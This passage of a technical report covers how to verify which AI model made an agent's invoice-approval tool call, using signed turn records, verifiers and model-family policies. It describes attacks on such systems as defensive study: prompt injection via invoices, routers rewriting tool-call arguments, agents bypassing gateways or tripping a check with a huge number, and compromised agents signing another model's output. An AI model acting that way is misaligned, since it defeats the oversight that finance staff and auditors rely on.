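| Model name | Requested and reported models in separate fields | No field of its own | One field, `model` |
| Endpoint | Yes | No, only the signer's address | No |
| Session or call | Session, turn and attempt | No | An identifier for the call |
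| Nonce | Yes | Optional, chosen by the client | No, only a unique ID chosen by the issuer |
| Time | Proxy's clock | Optional | Issuer's clock |
| Policy decision | No | No | Outcome and policies applied |

The AI Attestation Receipts draft differs because its purpose is to record whether a gateway let a request through to the provider, with outcomes such as ALLOWED and BLOCKED. A blocked request never gets a response, so the `model` field in its receipt can only hold the requested model. The lack of a response hash is the more serious gap for the invoice rule, because a receipt could show that someone sent A-large-2 a request at 14:07, but nothing in it would link that request to the approval of 4,800 euros.

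AEX covers the entire response, including the model name if the API includes one, but a reader needs the response itself to see the name. A separate field for the model name adds a few bytes and lets an auditor search a month of records for unexpected models.

An outsider who knows most of a request can also guess the rest from its hash. A nonce in the hash input helps only while it stays secret, and AEX returns the nonce inside the signed object. Ghosh handles this better for tool arguments. The signer mixes a random 32-byte secret into the hash and gives the secret only to the agent that made the call. The agent can later reveal the secret for that call without exposing the others. A company that sends its turn records to an outside log would benefit from doing the same for the request and response hashes.

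### What it costs

The delay is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer. Wang and Tian measured an added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, with one request at a time on a single machine. Signing took 0.107 milliseconds and checking the record took 0.143, also at the 95th percentile. They also sent 30 live requests to a real provider through a protected cloud server. The median request took about 3.3 seconds. Each live request used only one permitted route, so they tested the retry rules only against a simulated provider.

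Guan's prototype is similarly fast. Over 20 runs for each of five cases, the median time to verify a response ranged from 0.495 milliseconds for a simple response to 1.491 milliseconds for a stream that a trusted program had repackaged. Guan ran everything on one computer, with two proxy programs as the trusted intermediaries and a simulator in place of the provider, so these times are weak evidence of how the prototype would perform in a busy service on a real network.

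An Ed25519 signature, the type used in all these formats, takes 64 bytes of storage and a SHA-256 hash takes 32, so a signature and two hashes take 128 bytes. The invoice record is roughly 600 bytes when written as JSON with the other fields.

In a log of a million records, the keeper's inclusion proof adds about 20 hashes. The tree in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification behind the public logs of website certificates, roughly halves at each level, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576:

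20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A record with its proof is therefore about 1.2 kilobytes. The keeper doesn't have to store the proofs, because it can compute one from the tree when an auditor asks. A log of a million turns needs about 600 megabytes for the records and 64 megabytes for the tree's hashes. A very large operator can need much more. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assumes a similar 512 bytes per event and calculates half a terabyte a day for a million runs with a thousand events each.

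The requests and responses also need to be stored, because a hash is useful only to someone who still has the text it was computed from. If a request and its response average 20 kilobytes together, a million turns take 20 gigabytes, over thirty times as much as the records.

### Who holds the key

Waldrep argues in *Mediator Receipts* that the first question about any signed agent record is where the signing key is kept. Waldrep makes Pipelock, a proxy that signs such records, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the argument holds up without the product.

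| Where the key is | Who can't forge a record | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Anyone without access to that process | The agent, or an attacker who has taken it over |
| In a separate service run by the same operator | The agent | The operator's staff |
| With an outside party | The agent and the operator | The outside party |

If the agent's process holds the signing key, a signed record is still a self-report. A malicious invoice might contain hidden instructions that take over the accounts agent, which could then sign a record naming "A-large-2" for any turn, whichever model produced it. *Janus* (2026), a system for recording agents' actions, adds that if the process crashes after acting but before writing its log, the action has no entry.

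A separate service fixes both problems for traffic that passes through it. According to Waldrep, however, running Pipelock under the same user account as the agent removes the benefit, because the agent could then reach the key. The operator has to give the proxy its own account, container or machine. The operator also has to stop the agent from contacting the provider directly, or a turn can bypass the proxy and leave no record.

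That is probably enough for the company's own finance team, which wants to know whether the agent kept to the rule and has no reason to forge the answer. It is weaker evidence for an outside auditor, because the company that wants a clean report controls the proxy, its settings and its key. If staff can make the proxy sign "A-large-2" over a B model's response, the auditor is again left with the two identical histories from the previous section.

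Only a key outside the company's control deals with this, but that arrangement is also the hardest to find and to accept. Waldrep lists an outside signing service as planned and hasn't settled who would run it. Whoever does would handle every invoice and possibly the company's provider credentials. Wang and Tian put the key and the unencrypted text in a sealed part of the server's hardware that the gateway's owner can't read. They tested this by planting marked strings in a prompt, a response and a credential. An ordinary gateway exposed all three to its operator, and theirs exposed none.

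A company can also keep its own proxy and send each new log root to an outside witness, who signs the root only if it extends the previous ones. This stops staff from changing records after the witness has signed the root that covers them, but not from entering false records in the first place.

### A rule against self-reports

In Ghosh's PCM, the receiver of a message judges its claims by a fixed rule based on who wrote the supporting records. Suppose one agent tells another that the tests passed. The receiver checks the attached log records and marks the claim proven, unproven or failed. It never marks the claim proven if the only support is the sending agent's own report. A separate service holds all the signing keys and labels each record by who supplied it. An agent can't pass off its own report as independent evidence by writing that label into it, because the verifier doesn't read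 the label from the report.

Ghosh tested this on 926 messages from real runs, in which programs ran tests, fetched web pages, wrote files and asked people for approval. Of the 712 messages that were lies, PCM rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. A receiver that made no checks accepted all 712, and one that checked only the message's signature accepted 643. PCM marked as unproven all 72 claims that rested solely on an agent's own report. It rejected 2 of 83 honest messages because the web pages their senders had fetched returned an error.

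The benchmark did not test model identity, so its figure of 10 in 712 isn't an error rate for model names. PCM's four types of claim cover tests, approvals, contacted hosts and written files. The claim about hosts is the closest to a claim about model identity, but it could show only that an agent had contacted a provider's server, not which model had answered. Ghosh also designed both the protocol and the lies, so the benchmark wouldn't include any lie that Ghosh hadn't thought of.

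The rule is easy to apply here. The harness's log line would count as the agent's own report, and the proxy's turn record as evidence from someone else. In each of the 10 accepted lies, the sender cited a genuine record of something that had since changed, such as a test suite that passed before a later edit broke it. An agent could do the same here by presenting a genuine turn record from A-large-2, made that morning, with an approval that B-medium-1 chose in the afternoon.

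## Binding the signed turn to the tool call and checking the model family

Someone could present a genuine turn record from one model with an approval made by another. To catch this, the verifier has to find the approval inside the signed turn. This link between the call and the turn is the binding. Once the verifier has confirmed it, the model named in the record is evidence of which model made the approval, and the company can apply its rule about model families.

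The verifier should sit directly in front of the accounting system and be the only component with the credential for approving invoices. Otherwise the agent can bypass it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that checks agents' tool calls from a separate machine. In tests with two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still enabled, the model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway.

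### The verifier's steps

The turn record contains only a hash of the response, so the harness has to send the response as well. For each call to `approve_invoice`, the verifier takes ten steps:

1. It receives the tool call, the turn record and the full response.
2. It checks the record's signature with a public key it already holds.
3. It checks that the record is fresh. The session must be the current one, the response complete, and the time of receipt no more than five minutes ago.
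4. It hashes the response and compares the result with the hash in the record.
5. It looks for the call's identifier in the response, where it must appear exactly once.
6. It compares the tool name and every argument in the response with those in the call it received.
7. It marks the call as used, or refuses if the call already has a mark.
8. It looks up the family of each model named in the record.
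9. It applies the policy, and either permits the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide.
10. It saves the decision, and only then passes a permitted call to the accounting system.

Step 7 has to check for a mark and write one in a single operation. Otherwise, two copies of the call arriving together could both get through. Kodathala's gateway avoids the same problem with the one-time numbers on users' signed messages by storing each number only if it isn't already there, in one step. The gateway also rejects messages more than 300 seconds old by default. A time limit lets the verifier delete old marks, since it would refuse any later copy as stale.

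If the accounting system crashes before approving the invoice, the mark prevents the harness from trying again with the same record. The verifier could store the outcome next to the mark. A repeated call would then return the earlier outcome, or go to a person if no outcome was stored.

### Why the identifier isn't enough

A call's identifier is a label such as `call_81`, which doesn't depend on the call's contents. A faulty or hijacked harness could keep `call_81` and change 4,800 euros to 48,000, and a verifier that compared only identifiers would accept the altered call.

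Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, showed how much damage a changed argument can do. They simulated a router that rewrites one field in a coding agent's tool calls to weaken the security of the code. On APPS, a set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. Their defence is for the provider to sign

b = ( s, t, H(q), H(c) )

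where s is the session, t the turn, q the request, and c the ordered list of tool calls, with their identifiers, names and arguments, plus the reason the model stopped. H hashes the canonical form of each. A small program beside the agent recomputes b from what it received and accepts only an exact match. It reports different errors for an altered call, an altered request and a replayed turn. In their tests it rejected every tampered response and no honest ones.

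Signing only these parts keeps the signature valid if a router harmlessly reformats the response. But it leaves out identity fields, including the model's name, which the family check needs. The same signature has to cover the call and the name, or someone could pair a call from one turn with a model name from another. The invoice record covers both by hashing the whole response and listing the reported models. However, its proxy signs after the router has handled the response, so if the router changed the amount, the proxy would sign the false amount. Luo and colleagues' scheme avoids this weakness.

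The verifier also has to compare the arguments in the form the model emitted. In *CATP*, Linfeng Zhou (2026) examined a system that records permission decisions for later audit. Its adapter for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joined a command's separate arguments with spaces before hashing them. A command to delete one file called "old notes" would therefore have the same hash as a command to delete two files called "old" and "notes". An invoice system would make a similar mistake if it hashed "F-2071 4800" and dropped the currency. If the company wants a default currency, the accounting system can add it after the check.

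Zhou also found that the CATP verifier didn't fully compare a receipt with the log entry it cited. A receipt could have a valid signature and still contradict the entry, for example about the decision or the tool's name. The verifier accepted five such contradictions until Zhou added the missing checks.

Watching which calls get through isn't enough to test a verifier. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested Oathpost, a system that can check a tool call at four places on its way to the tool. Shaw made the checkpoints drop a call's arguments before asking for a decision. In 97 of 217 cases the decision didn't change, because the current policy didn't depend on the missing arguments. In those cases, only comparing the recorded request with the original revealed the fault. A verifier that dropped the invoice amount would likewise seem to work until someone added a spending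 limit.

### Why companies restrict model families

The finance team in the invoice example allows only family A because it has tested only those models. Test results transfer poorly between models. Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios against 15 models. Those that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused half.

A law or contract can also exclude a supplier. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over the company's objections to the use of its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting in August. But the Pentagon had also relied on a second rule, and on September 25 an appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Federal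 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude models from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from Defense Department work. A contractor might therefore have to keep Claude out of its defence projects while using it freely elsewhere. Its policy would need to vary by project and include effective dates, since the rules could change again.

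A third reason is independent review. If one model writes a payment report and another checks it, a company may want them to come from different families, because models with a common ancestor or similar training data may make the same mistakes. Ordinary software has this problem too. Oathpost runs two separately written policy engines and refuses to decide if they disagree, but the engines share some helper code. When Shaw planted faults in that code, five changed both engines' answers in the same way, so the engines still agreed. This test doesn't show how often two related models would miss the same error in a report.

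### Keeping the family list

Whether a model counts as a member of family A depends on why the company has the rule.

| Model | Rule allows only tested models | Rule excludes a supplier | Rule requires a reviewer from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a listed model | Not allowed until tested | Same supplier | Same family |
| Another company's fine-tuned copy | Not allowed until tested | Depends on the wording of the law or contract | Same family as the original |
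| Product with an undisclosed base model | Not allowed, because the vendor could change the base after the test | Not allowed, because the base could be the excluded supplier's | Not allowed, because the base could be the author's |

A single "family" column can't express this. Separate columns for each model's developer, version, known parent and test date work better, because each rule can use the ones it needs. If a product's base model is undisclosed, the company can require the vendor to name it and announce changes, although the company would still be relying on the vendor's own report.

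Aliases are a problem mainly for rules about testing, because the version behind "A-large" can change overnight. If the response gives the model's full name, the list needs only full names. If it repeats the alias, the verifier can't determine whether the finance team has tested the version that responded. It can't confirm the family either, unless the developer has promised that the alias will always refer to a model in that family.

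Requiring a new approval for every version is safe but can create a lot of work. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) measured the equivalent burden across 604 releases of 39 tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Asking the user again whenever a tool's input format changed would have taken 1,197 approvals. Asking only when a change might let the agent do something new, or when software couldn't tell, would have taken 645. Software can compare two input formats but can't tell from a new model name what changed, so the finance team has to rerun its tests. A fixed set of a few hundred old invoices might be enough for a minor version.

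The verifier should match the complete model name, including the provider, and never just the first few letters, because anyone can train a variant of a model and publish it as "A-large-2-finance". The AI Attestation Receipts draft therefore requires a provider-qualified model name.

Model names that aren't on the list should not pass by default. When Shaw tested Oathpost with an unrecognised or wrongly capitalised role, it used its default mode, which records decisions but blocks nothing. The same default for model names would let a misspelt or invented name bypass the rule.

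Each version of the list also needs a number and a hash, so an auditor looking at a March invoice can find the list that applied in March.

### Six calls under one policy

The company's policy for `approve_invoice` could be as short as this:

- **Record:** signed by proxy-key-3, complete, from the current session, at most 300 seconds old.
- **Call:** identical to the one in the signed response, and not used before.
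- **Model:** every reported model is on the family A list, which contains A-large-2 and A-small-2.
- **Unlisted name:** hold for the finance team, and refuse after one working day without an answer.
- **Model from another family, or any other failure:** refuse.

Here are six calls to approve invoice F-2071.

| Call | What the verifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A fresh record naming A-large-2, and a response containing the same call for 4,800 euros | Permit |
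| Unsigned | No turn record, because the harness contacted the provider directly | Refuse at step 2 |
| Altered amount | 4,800 euros in the signed response, 48,000 in the call | Refuse at step 6 |
| Reused record | A correct record and call, but the call already has a mark from two minutes earlier | Refuse at step 7 |
| Unknown alias | A response naming "A-latest", which isn't on the list | Hold at step 9 |
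| Fallback to another family | A request for A-large-2, but a response naming B-medium-1 | Refuse at step 9 |

The verifier would accept a fallback from A-large-2 to A-small-2, as intended. It would reject a response that began under A-large-2 and finished under B-medium-1, because the record lists both names and the policy applies to each.

The policy would also permit the original 4,800-euro approval, in which a dishonest provider ran B-medium-1 and reported it as A-small-2. The check can only use the name the proxy received. The policy does not cover a B model that influenced the decision in an earlier turn.

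### Recording the decision

Step 10 comes before the payment so that an approval can't go through without leaving a record. CATP and Oathpost both save the decision before answering. A crash between saving and paying can still leave a record of a permitted call that never ran. An auditor should treat the record as evidence of permission and look for the payment in the accounting system.

Acta is a draft format for such records. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a signed receipt with the tool's name, the decision ("allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval"), a reason, a hash of the policy and a hash of associated data such as the tool's input. Only the tool's name, the decision and the receipt's type, time and issuer are required, so a receipt for an "approve_invoice" call could be valid without either hash. The company should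 make both hashes compulsory for its own receipts.

Acta's decision receipt has no field for the model, but the company could record the model check in the format's optional evidence list, which allows custom categories. The entry could mark the check "satisfied" and give the hash of the turn record. This entry is the receipt signer's own claim unless another party has signed it with a key that the reader obtained separately and knows the signer doesn't control. If the company runs both the proxy and the verifier, using two different keys doesn't make the evidence independent. The proxy's signature on the turn record wouldn't count either, because Acta requires a signature on the evidence entry itself.

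AI Attestation Receipts includes a model field but no field for a hash of the tool call. The company can't simply add one, because verifiers must reject any receipt with an unlisted top-level field.

### Refusing or allowing when evidence is missing

Records will sometimes be missing for innocent reasons, such as a proxy restart or a response that breaks off early. Refusing calls without records delays invoices, and a long proxy outage would stop automatic approvals altogether.

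A rough calculation supports refusing the payment. Suppose a wrongly refused invoice costs 20 euros of staff time, and a wrong payment loses the full 4,800. Refusing then costs less on average whenever the chance that the payment is wrong exceeds 20/4,820, or about 0.4%. For a tool that only looks up purchase orders, a wrong call might cost almost nothing, so allowing the call and sending an alert makes more sense.

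This treats missing records as accidents, but an agent can also cause them. Oathpost's check for coding agents couldn't process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more, so it never requested a decision on calls that contained one. In sessions set to refuse on failure, it blocked the call. Under the default setting, it returned no verdict and only increased its count of missing records, leaving the call to the coding agent's own permission system. Shaw points out that an agent could trigger this by putting one large number in the call's arguments. A hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice could tell the agent to do this.

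Strict checking reduces how much work agents finish. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a gateway that restricts both what agents can do and what data they receive. Agents leaked protected data or carried out a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials without the gateway and 0.2% with it. The share of tasks they fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% with the gateway, but some of the tasks in the higher figure involved a leak. When the researchers counted only work that was both useful and safe, the gateway raised completion by about 22 percentage points. They tested a whole set of restrictions, so their results don't show how much refusing calls with missing records would alone reduce completed work. In a smaller banking test, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven tool calls that attackers had tried to cause, but also blocked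 one legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

Holding a call is often better than refusing it. In Millstone and colleagues' design, a held call runs only if an authorised person approves it through a channel that the agent can't read or forge, and it is refused if nobody answers in time. The approval has to cover the exact stored request, or the agent could get a payment of 4,800 euros approved and then submit one for 48,000. Their evaluation didn't test durable human approvals, so the practical problems, such as staff approving everything without reading it, are still an open question.

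A company introducing the check could first run it for a few weeks without blocking anything. It would then know how many genuine invoices the policy would have refused, and could fix the most common causes before enforcing it.

### A credential that names the model

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Ziling Zhou, 2026) ties the agent as a whole to a model. Each agent gets a certificate that records its provider, model and version, and a hash of all its tools. When the agent requests access, a verifier hashes its current tools and compares the result with the certificate. If any tool has been added or changed, the check fails until a person or organisation reauthorises the agent. Sub-agents may use only models that their parent agent is permitted to use.

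The certificate would detect some things that the turn check misses. If someone gave the accounts agent a `change_bank_details` tool, the certificate would stop matching, but a check on `approve_invoice` would not detect the new tool. The company could also reject an agent set up for a B model before the agent made its first request.

But the certificate names the model the agent is supposed to use. Zhou acknowledges that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run another model and sign its output, and every cryptographic check will pass. In one test, the system caught an agent that had a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4 but was using Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing the certified model with the one in use requires a trustworthy source for the latter, which the turn record provides, at least for the reported name. The turn check also handles ordinary fallbacks, where the model changes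 for a single request.

Zhou's certificates can also support family rules by using a different type of signature, which lets an agent prove that its model is on a permitted list without revealing which one it is. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1. This could help a vendor that will promise "not supplier X" but wants to keep its base model secret.

A company can use both, checking the certificate when the agent starts work and the turn record each time it approves an invoice.

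### How much delay the checks add

Published delays for systems that check tool calls range from 78 nanoseconds to 5.4 seconds, mostly because the papers timed different things. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) and *AgentWall* (2026) timed the decision logic alone. *Connection Escrow* (2026) timed how long a network connection waits for a separate verifier, and *APEX* (2026) timed complete payment requests. *GatewayBench* (2026) timed whole tool calls through MCP gateways, so its figures mostly reflect the tools and the gateways' search functions.

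| System | Time | What the measurement covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Control Protocol* | 78 to 832 nanoseconds | Decision logic, with all data in memory |
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | At most 0.03 ms | Policy decision |
| *AgentWall* | 0.198 ms on average | Policy evaluation |
| SchemaCaps (Ameur and colleagues) | 0.47 ms | A proxy checking a call's arguments against the approved format and a policy |
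| Agent certificates (Ziling Zhou) | About 0.62 ms | Certificate and tool checks, plus a log entry |
| *Connection Escrow* | 4.3 ms median, 32 ms with 16 agents at once | Holding a connection until the verifier answers |
| Oathpost (Shaw) | 39.5 to 91.8 ms median | The whole decision at each of four checkpoints, including the database record |
| CATP (Linfeng Zhou) | About 85 ms median | The whole check before a tool runs, including saving the decision |
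| *APEX* | 86.9 ms, against 8.0 ms without policy checks | A complete payment request |
| *GatewayBench* | About 0.1 to 5.4 seconds | A complete tool call |

None of these figures includes a model-family check, but looking up a name in a short list takes almost no time. Storage and communication probably account for most of the delay. In *Connection Escrow*, evaluating the policy took 24 microseconds of the 4.3 milliseconds. With Ziling Zhou's certificates, writing the log entry took 0.448 of the 0.62 milliseconds. Even 90 milliseconds would be hard to notice in an invoice approval that already waits several seconds for the model.

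## How a valid record can still name the wrong model

A false model name in a signed turn record can come from a dishonest provider, a router's settings, a tampered response or a stolen signing key. Even a correct name can mislead if the approved model only wrote out a decision that another model had made.

### A false name written before signing

The proxy signs whatever model name it receives, and that name can be false without anyone intending it. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, lets companies define their own names for models. In an example from LiteLLM's *Response Headers*, programs request "my-chat-model" and the router calls gpt-6-luna. The model field in the response is "often restamped to match the client", so it can read "my-chat-model" instead of gpt-6-luna.

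Suppose the company's router has an entry called "A-large-2", and during an outage an engineer points it at B-medium-1. The responses may still contain "A-large-2", which is on the family list, so the verifier permits the calls. An attacker would need write access to the router's configuration to cause the same result.

The response's HTTP headers, lines of metadata sent ahead of the body, contain better evidence. One LiteLLM header identifies the deployment that answered, and another gives the number of fallbacks. A proxy that hashes only the body would miss both, so it should copy them into the signed record. The company also has to keep old versions of the router's configuration, or an auditor won't be able to look up which model the deployment identifier referred to in March.

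A separate field for the model's name isn't always enough. LiteLLM tried one for its automatic routers, but common client libraries discarded the unfamiliar field before callers could read it, according to the *v1.100.0* release notes. Operators can instead have those routers put the serving model's name in the standard field.

### Reused records and altered calls

An attacker can reuse a genuine record only by controlling the harness, or by having a copy of the record and response and a way to submit calls. The verifier blocks reuse by enforcing a five-minute limit and marking used calls, and it logs the refusal. But if the company runs two verifiers with separate lists of used calls, someone could submit the same approval to both within five minutes. The verifiers need a shared list, and the accounting system should refuse to pay invoice F-2071 twice anyway.

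To change a call after it is signed, someone must control the harness or its connection to the verifier. The verifier catches this change, and its log will contain both amounts, 4,800 and 48,000. It can't detect a change made after its check, on the way to the accounting system. An auditor would find that change only by comparing the saved decisions with the payments.

### Traffic that avoids the proxy

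A harness can bypass the proxy if it has a credential and an open network route to a provider. The verifier then refuses the call because it has no turn record. If the harness used the company's credential, the provider's bill will also list a request that is missing from the proxy's log.

The refusal protects only the turn that contains the tool call. A harness could get its decision from B-medium-1 directly and then ask A-large-2, through the proxy, to write the call. The verifier would receive a valid record naming A-large-2.

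### What a router can see and change

TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, protects data between the two ends of a single connection. When the proxy sends a request to a router, that connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request, chooses a provider and opens a second encrypted connection. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that the router therefore holds the entire exchange as readable text, including prompts, credentials and tool calls. It can change any of this before passing it on, and the encryption on both connections will still be intact. (Their remedy is to handle the text inside protected hardware.)

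Besides changing the model's name or the amount, a malicious router could therefore add instructions to the request. In each case the proxy would sign the result and all ten of the verifier's steps would pass.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers for outright attacks. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency using a planted key. Two used triggers to evade detection, so a short test could miss such attacks. About 2% of the routers injected code, but the sample consisted of free and resold services, which may not resemble the routers a finance department would use.

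*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for subtler problems at 20 routers selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers sent the same questions to each router and to the official services, then compared the accuracy of the answers. The test flagged seven of the ten routers that undercut the official prices and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few routers, the difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.07). One cheap router answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, against 100% for the official service.

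The responses mostly named the requested model, so the names gave little sign of these problems. Wu and colleagues don't conclude that the flagged routers had substituted another model, because changed instructions or settings can also lower accuracy. When they retested 35 router-and-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag.

Four of the 20 routers also returned tool calls when the request had disabled tools. They returned 30 such calls in the first round, 24 of them from one router, and none in the second. The official services returned none in either round. Wu and colleagues found no injected content in 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup requests, though the requests weren't designed to trigger hidden attacks.

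Token counts may be a useful warning sign. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official services did for identical requests. Either hidden instructions or false accounting would explain the surplus. A proxy could record the counts with almost no overhead, but the router reports them and could falsify them.

Agents are poor at noticing altered responses on their own. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used their own router to insert malicious actions into responses sent to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added protection, the agents blocked none of the 400 attacks, which had four levels of subtlety. Lists of permitted actions and a review by another model helped, but neither fully solved the problem.

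A provider's signature over both the tool call and the model's name would expose a change to either. Luo and colleagues' signatures don't cover the name, but the program beside the agent is set up in advance with the key each route should use, so it rejects a response signed with another provider's key or one whose signature the router has removed. A router might still swap two models from the same provider undetected if they share a key.

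### A stolen signing key

Someone who steals proxy-key-3 can sign a record naming A-large-2 for a turn that never took place, and the signature will be valid. A malicious software update can steal a key. Fu and colleagues cite two LiteLLM releases that stole credentials, both published in March 2026 on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.

The verifier can guard against a stolen signing key by also requiring proof that the record is in the proxy's append-only log. An attacker who has only the signing key can't add entries, as long as a different key signs the log's roots. An attacker who controls the whole proxy can both sign and log a false turn, but the provider's usage records won't contain a matching request. Keeping the signing key in a hardware module prevents copying, though an attacker inside the proxy could still use it.

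### A provider that misreports its model

If a provider runs B-medium-1 but reports A-large-2, signing the response would only add a second signature to the false name. That signature might still help in a dispute, because the provider couldn't deny having reported A-large-2.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use and treats companies that lie about which model they have deployed as a distinct threat. It rates none of the 20 as adequate against such a company with a state's resources. Any remaining evidence has to come from the model's behaviour or from the provider's computers.

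An honest provider can also change how a correctly named model behaves. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for safeguards that had altered some Claude Fable 5 answers without notice when the company suspected distillation. Anthropic said such requests would instead fall back visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. Before that change, a record could have correctly named Fable 5 even though the model wasn't behaving as it had in a customer's tests. A provider can also switch models without telling users at the time. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as saying it still planned to add rerouting notices to its coding apps.

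### Writing a tool call and making the decision

The finance team's rule is meant to ensure that a tested model judges each invoice. The turn record shows which model reportedly wrote the tool call, but in an agent that uses several models, a different one may have judged the invoice.

Anthropic's *Advisor tool* lets one model make a decision and another write the resulting call. A cheaper model, the executor, does most of the work and can consult a more capable advisor partway through a response. The advisor reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens, and the executor continues. Avilla (2026) explains in *Advisor*, a guide to a similar set-up, that a mid-tier model does well until it reaches "the one decision in the task that needed more judgment". If the executor then calls `approve_invoice`, the judgement behind the call may have come from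 the advisor, even though the executor wrote it.

The response lists the advisor in its usage figures, so a proxy that copies only the main model field will miss it. The customer can read advice from Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic encrypts advice from Claude Opus 5 and decrypts it only on its own servers, for the executor. When the advice is encrypted, an auditor can learn which model the executor consulted, but not whether the advisor recommended approval. The executor and advisor are both Claude models, so this wouldn't break a rule about model families, but a rule that allows only tested versions should cover the advisor too.

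Later requests may not contain this evidence. When LiteLLM resends the conversation history, it removes the advisor's blocks so that other providers don't receive data in Anthropic's format. A record made on the provider's side of the router would then show the executor's next turn without the advice that preceded it.

The model can also change during a conversation. Anthropic's apps switch models by default when a safety check flags a message. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. The model that approves an invoice may therefore be continuing from another model's analysis.

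Many agents split the work between two models, with one as planner and the other as executor. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried all 16 pairings of four models on five sets of tasks. On software repairs, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points above what the two models would achieve working separately for the same money. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8.1 points below that baseline. On questions about financial documents, the pairing made little difference.

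Whether the planner or the executor mattered more depended on the task. The executor read roughly 200 times as many tokens as the planner wrote, and it typically cost six times as much. A log of such a team's turns could therefore list the executor in most entries, even on tasks where the plan determined the result.

A plan in the log doesn't establish which model made the decision either. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that an executor may depart from its plan or faithfully follow a bad one. The executor made the decision that mattered in the first case, and the planner did in the second.

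### Testing the claim "model A decided"

For the invoice rule, a workable definition is that A-large-2 made the decision if it had the relevant documents, was free to approve or refuse, and would have refused if the documents had not matched. An auditor with the stored request can test the last condition by changing only the purchase order amount, from 4,800 to 4,300 euros, and running the request again.

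Here are three ways the company's agent could approve invoice F-2071:

- **One model alone.** A-large-2 receives the invoice, the purchase order and the company's rules. It compares the amounts and calls `approve_invoice`.
- **A planner with an executor.** B-medium-1 reads the documents and writes "F-2071 matches its order, approve 4,800 euros". A-large-2 receives this plan along with the documents and makes the call.
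- **A restated instruction.** B-medium-1 reads the documents. A-large-2 receives only the sentence "Call `approve_invoice` for F-2071, 4,800 euros" and does so.

The tool call is the same each time, the turn record names A-large-2, and the policy permits the payment.

| | One model alone | Planner with executor | Restated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did A have the documents? | Yes | Yes | No |
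| Could A have refused? | Yes | Yes, if its instructions let it overrule the plan | Only by disobeying |
| What happens with a 4,300-euro order? | A should refuse | A may refuse or follow the plan | A still approves, because it never sees the order |
| Did model A decide? | Yes | Depends on the rerun | No |

When there is a planner, the rerun shows whether A-large-2 was checking the plan or copying it. The auditor should repeat the rerun, perhaps 20 times, because the output varies. If A refuses the mismatched invoice every time, the auditor can fairly say that A decided, even though B had recommended approval. If A approves every time, B's plan determined the outcome. If A refuses in 12 of the 20 runs, no single model's name describes the decision well. The rerun works only if the provider still offers the same version of A-large-2 and that version behaves as it did in March.

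Summaries cause a less obvious problem. Suppose B-medium-1 summarizes a 40-page invoice for A-large-2 and leaves out a credit note for returned goods. A then compares the summary with the order and approves too large a payment. A made the decision in the ordinary sense, but based it on what B included. The finance team's tests of A on complete invoices wouldn't have covered this.

### What signed requests and earlier turns add

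A signature on the response alone can't distinguish the three approvals, because the responses may be identical. The requests differ, so the turn record also contains a hash of the request. An auditor with the stored requests can see that A-large-2 received the documents in the first two cases and only an instruction in the third.

The request doesn't show who wrote the instruction, but earlier turns might. If B-medium-1's turn went through the same proxy, the auditor can search the stored responses for the sentence and find it under B's name. If no earlier response contains it, it could have come from an employee, a template in the harness, or a model that the harness contacted without using the proxy, and the auditor can't tell which from the records.

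A full sequence of turns also helps assign responsibility when something goes wrong. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) proposes a rule for teams that get stuck in a loop. The planner is responsible if it keeps giving essentially the same command despite repeated errors, and the executor is responsible if it keeps producing abnormal results while the planner tries new approaches. Identifying either pattern requires more than one turn.

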